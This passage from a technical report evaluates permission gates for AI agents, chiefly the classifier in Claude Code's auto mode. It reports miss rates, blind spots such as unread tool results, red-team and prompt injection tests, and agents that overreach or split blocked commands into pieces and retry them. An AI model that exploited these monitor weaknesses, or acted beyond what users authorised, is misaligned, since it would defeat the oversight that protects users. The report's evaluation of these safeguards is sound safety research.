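Adding the missing condition may not be enough either. Zheng and colleagues extended the delete operation to also check for references to the file. This worked when another program had finished adding a reference before the deletion began. When the two operations overlapped, the check missed the unfinished reference, and the operation deleted a file that a job still needed in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first prevented the error in all 100 trials and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

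### The same check failed in 45.5% of one test and 0.2% of another

A common way to add a gate is to read the record, check it in the agent's software and then send an ordinary write. Zheng and colleagues call this a preflight check. The database doesn't test anything when the write arrives, so it won't detect a change made to the record in the short gap between the check and the write.

In the scripted test, the experimenters made the change inside that gap, so the preflight check missed every harmful change. Its 45.5% rate of unsafe writes is therefore the share of actions with a harmful change (1,600 of 3,520), the same rate as with no check at all. In a separate timed test, up to 16 programs changed records at random moments while agents worked, and the preflight check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts in any setting.

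The length of the gap explains the difference. If changes to a record arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a gap of length $w$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda w}$$

In the busiest timed tests, a change arrived during about three-quarters of the agents' 0.3-second pauses, which implies about 4.6 changes per second. The preflight check and write took roughly 0.3 milliseconds. At that rate, the chance of a change during that time is about 0.14%, which fits the observed maximum.

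In a real company, facts will usually change far less often, but the gap between the check and the write may be much longer. If a record changes once an hour on average, a change will fall within a 0.3-millisecond gap about once in 12 million actions. If a language model takes five seconds to judge the call after reading the facts, the chance of a change is 0.14%. If a member of staff takes an hour to approve it, the chance is 63%. A fast check immediately before the write removes most of the accidental risk, even if a slower judge or a person has already approved the action. Only a check inside the write removes the remaining risk, including from changes that someone times on purpose.

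Moving part of the check to another service leaves a similar gap. When Zheng and colleagues checked authorization in a separate service before the write, 9.1% of scripted actions were unsafe, compared with at most 0.5% in the timed test.

### What rechecking costs

The average cost of rechecking one proposed action has five parts:

$$C = r\,c_r + v\,c_v + t\,c_t + h\,b\,c_p + m\,c_m$$

- $r$ is the number of records to read, and $c_r$ is the cost of each read.
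- $v$ is the number of conditions to test, and $c_v$ is the cost of each test.
- $t$ is the average number of retries, and $c_t$ is the cost of each.
- $h$ is the chance that a harmless change occurs before the action, $b$ is the share of those changes that make the system replan, and $c_p$ is the cost of replanning.
- $m$ is the average number of extra model calls that the check itself makes, and $c_m$ is the cost of each.

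The resources used can be measured in seconds, tokens or money. The formula leaves out replanning after harmful changes because every safe design has to do it.

An agent may retry an action after a last-moment change or an uncertain result. If a refund request times out, the refund may still have gone through, and sending it again could pay the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends first checking whether the action has already taken effect. The check adds a read to $c_t$ but can prevent a duplicate refund.

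Replanning after facts change can take far more time and tokens than any other step. In one *CoAgent* case, an agent set up a test copy of a service while another agent was repairing the service's settings. Discarding the first agent's work and restarting took about 29 seconds. Telling that agent what had changed and letting it fix only the affected setting took 6.4 seconds. Across ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, restarting after conflicts used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after the other.

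Here is one worked example in seconds, for an action that depends on five records. It compares a version check, a full scan, ATR's selective check and a design that asks a language model whether each change matters. The inputs are:

- Assumed: each read takes 0.05 seconds, and all four designs read all five records.
- Measured by Lyu and colleagues: testing the conditions takes 0.0026 seconds with a full scan and about 0.00001 seconds with the selective check, both at 4,093 recorded reads.
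- Assumed: comparing version numbers takes no time.
- Assumed: 2% of actions need one retry, which repeats the five reads.
- Assumed: 10% of actions meet a harmless change and another 5% meet a harmful one.
- Measured in the single *CoAgent* case: replanning takes 29 seconds.
- Assumed: the language model takes 4 seconds per change and always recognizes a harmless one.

| Cost per action (seconds) | Version check | Full scan | Selective check | Model judges changes |
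|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Tests | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Retries | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Needless replans | 2.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Extra model calls | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| Total | 3.155 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.855 |

The version check has about 12 times the overhead of either method that tests conditions, almost entirely because of needless replans. The selective check reduces overhead by only about 1% compared with the full scan. With these inputs, a developer should write testable conditions first and leave selective checking for later, unless each test is slow or needs a call to another system.

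The ranking is not very sensitive to the assumed 10%. The version check would be faster than the full scan only if harmless changes affected fewer than about one action in 11,000. If the agent could repair its plan in 6.4 seconds instead of starting again, the version check's total would fall to about 0.9 seconds, close to the total for the design that uses a language model.

The formula covers only running costs. It leaves out the work of writing the conditions and keeping them up to date, which a version check doesn't require. Errors should also be counted separately. In *CoAgent*, agents misjudged whether a change mattered in 5 of 100 trials, and one such mistake with a payment could cost more than all the saved time is worth.

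The chance of a harmless change, $h$, is the input that most needs measuring, because Lyu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both fixed their mix of changes in advance. A company can estimate $h$ from its own logs by counting how often the records behind a pending action changed before the action ran, and how many of those changes made a condition false.

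## What do gates in everyday use show?

The experiments described so far used simulated customers and small sets of tasks. Some gates run in commercial products, and Anthropic has published error rates for one of them, Claude Code's auto mode. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most of these actions. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a language model makes most of these approval decisions.

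Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, gives the order in which auto mode treats a proposed action:

1. Fixed rules come first. The user or the company can allow or forbid certain commands, or require a person's approval for them. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
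2. Reading, and editing files in the project folder, need no check, with a few exceptions such as protected locations.
3. A language model, called the classifier, judges everything else, mainly shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and network requests.

This resembles the hybrid gate described earlier, because the classifier cannot override a rule that forbids a command.

The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

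The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's instruction file. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad action, or tool results, which can contain injected instructions. PolicyGuard, the airline gate described earlier, checks facts against tool results, but auto mode's classifier cannot. For example, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up.

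Anthropic tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages made it miss fewer dangerous actions, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Consent has to be specific. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, hold even if the user asks for an exception.

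After a refusal, the agent can try something else. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In March, a run with nobody to ask ended at this point. According to the current documentation, the agent in such a run keeps working without carrying out the refused action. If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

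The refusal message has also changed since March, when the agent received the classifier's reason. In most sessions it now gets only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, small models made far fewer unsafe retries when the notice named the failed condition. Claude may need less help than those models, but Anthropic gives no figures on how the change affected its recovery after a block.

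### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

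Anthropic doesn't give intervals. Those in the last column come from Wilson's formula, which treats every case as independent. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of cases and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, and 9/52 gives an interval from 9.4% to 29.7%. The true miss rate on such actions could therefore be below one in ten or close to one in three. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, so the percentages may be averages over several runs.)

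The second stage can release a flagged action but can't block one the first stage allowed, so it can only reduce false alarms and add misses. It released about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

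If 0.4% of calls are wrongly refused, about 15% of the 40-call episodes described earlier would contain at least one wrong refusal. Anthropic says a wrong refusal usually requires only one retry. It doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate per checked action is higher than 0.4%.

Even a rate this low can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous calls in every 10,000 and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so only 17% of its refusals would be correct. If one call in 100 were dangerous, 68% would be correct. Anthropic has not published this proportion for real use.

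These figures describe an older version of the gate. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it blocks many more kinds of action. Anthropic's August article on the new default gives new miss rates but no new false positive rate.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

The case for the new default rests on how people handle approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do refuse other kinds of request.

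A controlled study gives more direct evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

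The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

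The gap is far too large to be chance, but it may be smaller in real work. A tester in a disposable environment has little to lose by clicking "approve", and the owner of a production database would probably check the command more closely. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which should make them easier to judge than the ambiguous requests that caused most of the March misses. Anthropic hasn't published the commands or said how many different ones there were.

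The study also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused legitimate commands, so a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on his weblog, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what the user would otherwise do. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and for those users almost any working gate is an improvement. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

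### What ordinary sessions can and can't show

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

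These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 10,000, which would make auto mode look slightly worse. Auto mode would look worse whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work.

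The productivity claim has even less evidence behind it. Anthropic says that in Team and Enterprise companies that adopted auto mode, people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes that developers submit for review). Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between users.

Auto mode may well have caused some of that increase, since an agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more in a day. But the same figure could arise without any such effect:

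- Developers who already used Claude heavily may have been the first to switch.
- People may choose auto mode for routine tasks that produce many small pull requests.
- If the comparison is between earlier and later months, other changes in the same period, such as better models, would count as gains from auto mode.

The number of pull requests also leaves out their size and quality, and whether anyone accepted them.

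In *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Removing most of the prompts would greatly increase that time almost by definition, so the figure measures convenience more than completed work.

One customer in the article, the software company Gusto, found an auto mode denial in about 10% of its session transcripts. This rate can't show that the classifier is useful or that it doesn't hold up legitimate tasks, though Vorwerck takes it as evidence of both. If each session had about 26 checked calls, false alarms at the March rate of 0.4% would alone produce a denial in 10% of sessions. Someone would have to review the denials to find out how many were correct.

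Three customers keep a person in charge of some actions, which suggests limits to their trust in the gate. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each action when Claude comments on a colleague's pull request. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks every tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are unlikely to be typical.

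### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more context about commands, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

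Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates include attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes, so the held-out result is better evidence. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes led to more false alarms.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the test shows little about the gate itself, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average.

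A gate made more difference in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks (137 attempts) succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% (42 attempts) succeeded when its automatic reviewer was on. A competitor paid for this test, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it left out any protection in the companies' own browser extensions.

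Willison would like more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package looks like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81.0% of unsafe actions. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The 32 requests of each kind vary in how precisely the user names the target, how many items the request could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

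For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel the user's own jobs for that ticket, but the system also has similarly named jobs that belong to other people or other tickets. The researchers decided in advance what the agent could affect for each request, and an action counts as unsafe if it affects anything else.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 state-changing actions:

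| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Not checked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The interval for the 81.0% runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. The coverage gap consists of 93 of the 253 actions, which were of a kind that auto mode approves without consulting the classifier.

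Coverage and the difficulty of the cases both contribute to the high miss rate. Let $u$ be the share of unsafe actions that skip the classifier and $m$ the classifier's miss rate on the rest. Then

$$\text{overall miss rate} = u + (1-u)\,m$$

In the stress test, $u$ is 51/142, or 36%, and $m$ is 70.3%, so the overall miss rate is 81%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the actions it checked, as in Anthropic's test, the overall rate would have been 47%. If it had checked every action at the same miss rate, the overall rate would have been 70.3%. The difficulty of the cases therefore explains more of the gap between 17% and 81% than incomplete coverage does.

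The cases were difficult because Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling them apart often requires facts about the system, such as who owns a job, and those facts are in tool results that the classifier doesn't read. The classifier did better when a single command affected many items. Its miss rate was 77.6% for the broadest requests and 94.4% for requests with one named target, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

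The choice of cases also explains the false positives. Most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's test were presumably routine, while nearly every safe action in the stress test resembled a forbidden one. The classifier wrongly blocked 34.8% of safe actions in high-impact settings, such as production systems, and 9.2% in low-impact ones. Restarting services accounted for 13 of the 22 wrong refusals, partly because the agent split up blocked commands and retried the pieces, each of which counted separately.

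Ji and colleagues stress that their rates don't apply to ordinary use and don't contradict Anthropic's. Neither set of cases is a random sample of the dangerous actions that developers encounter, so nobody knows the miss rate for typical work.

The researchers also compared complete tasks with and without auto mode. Safe success rose from 38 of the 128 requests (29.7%) to 42 (32.8%). With one run per request, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. The gain came from service restarts, where safe success rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. The classifier blocked only one unsafe action in that group and 13 safe ones, so it is hard to credit the gain to correct refusals.

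A language model decided whether each action was safe. A human agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions, and reversing the other six labels would lower the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 points.

### Judging a command by its effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of the tasks and completed 44.0% safely. In another 18.3% it declined or stopped to ask before any harm occurred.

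These figures test auto mode's design more than the product customers use, because neither the agent nor the classifier ran on an Anthropic model. Without an approval step, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and safely completed 57.4%. But that run used different agent software, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode.

In a fairer comparison, the researchers kept the agent, the judging model and Claude Code the same and replaced only the approval method with their own system, Caper. Caper first runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then receives a short report of what the command did, including changed files and attempted network connections. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. With Caper, the share of tasks that caused harm fell from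 14.8% to 10.0%, and safe completion was about the same, at 45.5%.

The difference was much larger on a second set of 102 tasks, in which an ordinary-looking command starts a program that also destroys a file. A gate that reads only the command cannot tell this program from a harmless one. Harm still occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with Auto mode's method and in 6.9% with Caper. Caper also wrongly blocked fewer commands in matching tasks with a harmless program (2.0% against 3.9%).

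Running commands early is risky because restoring the workspace can't recall an email or undo a change on another server. Caper therefore needs to keep the trial run off the network. Caper also observes only one run, and a program might behave differently the next time. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once and didn't test Caper against an attacker who adapts to it.

The comparison excluded Codex's automatic reviewer because, by default, it reviews only requests to act outside the workspace. Most of the harmful actions in these tests would never have reached it. The low attack rate in the Trajectory Labs test therefore doesn't predict how well Codex prevents damage inside a project.

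### Google's policies in plain language

Google offers a similar check, called semantic governance policies and still in preview, for companies that build their own agents. According to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, a language model outside the agent compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with the company's rules, which staff write in ordinary language. If the call fails either test, the system blocks it and replaces the agent's response with a denial message.

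In Google's example, a finance team's agent has one rule: before an earnings release, it may send unreleased results only to addresses inside the company. It can email them to the controller but not to an outside investor. In another case, the agent reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. No company rule mentions deletions, but the check on the user's request stops the call because the user never asked to delete anything.

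The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so a rule that depends on the date of the earnings release works only if someone has put that date in the agent's instructions. The system doesn't check streamed responses, which reach the user piece by piece as the model writes them.

Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends starting with a dry run, in which the system records its verdicts without blocking anything. The logs include the judge's reasons, so before any customer is affected, a company can count the legitimate calls the gate would have refused. A dry run can't show how the agent would respond to those refusals. Help Net Security reports no miss rate, false positive rate or task results for the system, so for now each company has to measure these for itself.

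## How should a trial be designed so that its result can be believed?

A company that wants to know what a gate does to its own agent can choose among four kinds of test:

| Design | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The gate judges recorded calls | Which recorded calls the gate would refuse | How the agent would react |
| Dry run | The gate judges live calls and logs its decisions, but every call runs | Refusal rate, delay and crashes on current traffic | How the agent would react |
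| Simulated trial | The gate refuses calls in a working loop with a simulated customer | Task success, violations, recovery and cost on the test tasks | Whether real customers and requests are similar |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which real users get the gate | The gate's effect on those users | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Each design costs more and carries more risk than the one above it, so it makes sense to work down the table and stop if the gate does badly.

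### Why replay cannot measure task success

Replaying a recording of the customer with the economy ticket correctly shows that the gate would have refused the cancellation. But the next line of the recording is still the agent's promise of a refund, which makes no sense after a refusal.

Suppose the company has 100 recorded episodes and the gate would refuse a call in 30 of them. Fifty of the other 70 succeeded. In live use, the success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if the agent never recovers from a refusal, to 80%, if it always does. The recordings can't narrow this range, because recovery depends on steps that never took place.

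A dry run has the same limitation, but the gate reads current data, so it can reveal slow lookups and missing permissions that a replay would not.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restart the agent in the middle of a failed run to test whether a second model could rescue it by replacing a single action. In a simulated back office, they restore the state just before the chosen step and check that every earlier tool result matches the recording exactly. They then run the replacement action and let the same agent continue, repeating this five times. Because some runs recover on a second try anyway, they also restart the agent five times with its original action as a placebo, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's.

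The same method could measure the effect of a refusal. Researchers would run several continuations from the same restored state, letting the forbidden call run in some and refusing it in others. The difference in success is the quantity $r - a$ from the earlier formula, which the published gate trials could only infer from overall results. This requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly, which rules out most production systems.

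Canale and Soulis also found that skill at judging recorded runs may not carry over to live ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing runs it knew had failed, but it was the weakest of five at supervising live runs, when it didn't know how they would end.

### Step 1: change only the gate

The gated and ungated agents should differ only in the gate, because the effect of a different prompt or turn limit could be mistaken for the effect of the gate. Both should use the same harness, model, settings, tasks and simulated customer. Their runs should alternate over the same days, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

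A trial should separately check the software that holds the gate. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks under four gate settings. Im first compared the benchmark's ordinary agent with the same agent inside the gate software, with every gate switched off. Both succeeded on 18 of the 50 airline tasks, but each succeeded on 7 that the other failed.

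Outcomes changed on 14 of 50 tasks although no gate was active, which indicates roughly how much chance contributes to any comparison with one run per task. This variation also makes the check weak. The difference in success was zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −15 to +15 points. Im accepts that the check doesn't prove the software harmless.

### Step 2: separate the refusals from everything else

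A gate that uses a language model adds extra model calls, refusals and explanations all at once. If a trial compares only the full gate with no gate, nobody can tell which of these made the difference. Two intermediate versions separate them:

| Version | Judges each change | Refuses | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | No | No | No |
| Silent gate | Yes | No | No |
| Gate with a fixed message | Yes | Yes | No |
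| Full gate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The silent gate makes the same model calls as the other gates but lets every change through, so comparing it with no gate shows the effect of the added delay. Comparing the fixed-message gate with the silent gate shows the effect of blocking alone, and comparing the full gate with the fixed-message gate shows the effect of adding a reason. Im's lightest setting was a silent gate, but the published tests compare only the strictest setting with no gate.

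A second look at a proposal might help even without a gate. To test this, researchers can give the ungated agent as many extra model calls as the gated agent gets, and have it use them to review its own proposals. Reddy and colleagues list such a reflection step among the baselines they did not test.

An agent that never changes anything is another useful baseline, because it can earn a fair score by refusing every request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% on its retail tasks.

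The trial should also include a domain where the gate has little or nothing to prevent, as Reddy and colleagues did with self-enforcing tools. If the success rate changes there, something other than correct refusals is responsible.

In Im's trial, retail turned out to be such a domain. Without gates, the agent made a change it should have withheld in 0.8% of retail episodes, compared with 19.3% of airline episodes. Yet with GPT-4.1 as the agent, there were 17 pairs of retail runs in which only the run with the strictest gates went wrong, and 4 in which only the run without them did.

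The logs showed a likely cause: the gate's language model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status came at character 950, so the gate rejected a valid change five times, mostly citing a lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. Tool results were longer than 800 characters in 59.4% of cases in the shop and 27.5% at the airline.

Im traced faults of this type in two episodes, so they may not explain the whole difference. The gates didn't clearly reduce forbidden changes at the airline either. Because these results come from a gate with a known fault, they provide little evidence about gates that receive the full record.

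### Step 3: score violations with a separate checker

A working gate always scores perfectly against its own rules, so a trial needs a separate count of violations. Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate list of requirements for their outcome checker, which reads the database's log of changes. The checker marked all 100 trials of their five undeclared hazards as unsafe, while one built from the guard's own conditions would have marked none. But the researchers developed the checker and the guard for the same set of tasks, so both could still miss the same problems.

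Im's results are discouraging for using a language model to judge transcripts. Two people labelled 120 episodes without knowing the gate setting, the agent's model or any automatic score. They confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should not have made. As judges, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered fully correct.

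When GPT-4.1-mini judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Checking the judge's consistency alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

A far simpler check caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. Im defined those 11 cases partly by the presence of an unexpected change, which made them easier for this check to catch. The check missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about a change to be wrong. In most of the episodes it missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

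Human labels are imperfect too. The two labellers, Im and a colleague, agreed on policy compliance in 65% of episodes, and in 74% after meeting to settle the criteria. A trial therefore needs a written definition of each violation, with examples, before anyone labels a run.

### Step 4: freeze the rules and the analysis

Developers who can see the test tasks may write rules that fit those tasks and fail on new ones. Reddy and colleagues think testing frozen gates on unseen tasks would be cleaner than the test they ran.

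Researchers divide the tasks into two parts before writing any rules, keeping variants of the same request in the same part. They develop the gate on one part, then finalize its rules, prompts and refusal messages before looking at the other. If they change the gate after that, they need fresh tasks. When Im discovered the 800-character fault, Im reported the original results instead of repairing the gate and rerunning the trial.

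Researchers also need to choose the outcomes in advance, or they can pick whichever measure looks good. Im named two outcomes in advance for each of four combinations of domain and model, which makes eight tests. The smallest p-value was 0.030, from the retail runs described above. If the gates had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight would have a p-value that low about 22% of the time. Im used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, raising 0.030 to 0.24.

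Excluding episodes can bias a result just as easily. A reasonable rule is to repeat both runs of a pair if the model provider's service fails. If the gate itself crashes or times out, the episode should stay in the analysis, because a customer would have experienced the same fault.

### Step 5: run enough different tasks

Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so 250 runs of 50 tasks usually contain less information than single runs of 250 tasks. An analysis that treats them as independent can report far too narrow an interval. A paired bootstrap avoids this by resampling tasks:

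1. For each task, subtract the success rate without the gate from the success rate with it.
2. Draw 50 tasks from the 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat the draw many times (Reddy and colleagues used 20,000 draws) and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Reddy and colleagues ran each version 750 times in their replication. Treating those runs as independent would give an interval of about 4.8 points either side of the 12.3-point gain. Resampling tasks gave an interval from 4.1 to 21.3 points, almost twice as wide.

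**Zero violations.** A trial without a single violation doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the data still allow, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 episodes, this gives a limit of about 1% on the violation rate. If the 300 episodes are 50 tasks run six times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, the effective number of episodes is close to 50 and the limit is about 6%. ATR's 210,000 runs of 15 cases are an extreme example of the same problem.

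**Differences in success.** Suppose a company wants to detect a rise in success from 60% to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent episodes per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

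Pairing lowers this number because some tasks are easy or hard for both versions, and comparing the versions on the same task removes that variation. Let $D$ be the share of pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails. With one pair of runs for each task, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(D - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2}$$

If the two outcomes in a pair were unrelated, $D$ would be 47% and the company would again need about 1,470 pairs. In Im's test of the gate software, $D$ was 28%, which would require only about 870 pairs.

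**Repeated runs.** Running the same tasks more often helps only up to a point. With $T$ tasks and $m$ runs of each per version, the variance of the measured gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{T}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is how much the gate's true effect varies from task to task, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance from chance between runs, added over both versions. More runs shrink only the second term. The table assumes that $\sigma_b$ is 30 points, about what Reddy and colleagues' intervals imply, and that $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.19:

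| Tasks | Runs per task | Episodes per version | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 14 points |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 12 points |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 6 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 4 points |

With these inputs, no number of repeats on 50 tasks would make a 5-point gain detectable. The company would need at least about 280 different tasks. Reddy and colleagues' data fit this pattern: their interval was about 17 points wide with both 5 and 15 runs per task. Repeats are still necessary for measuring pass^k.

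### Step 6: check the tasks, the customers and the records

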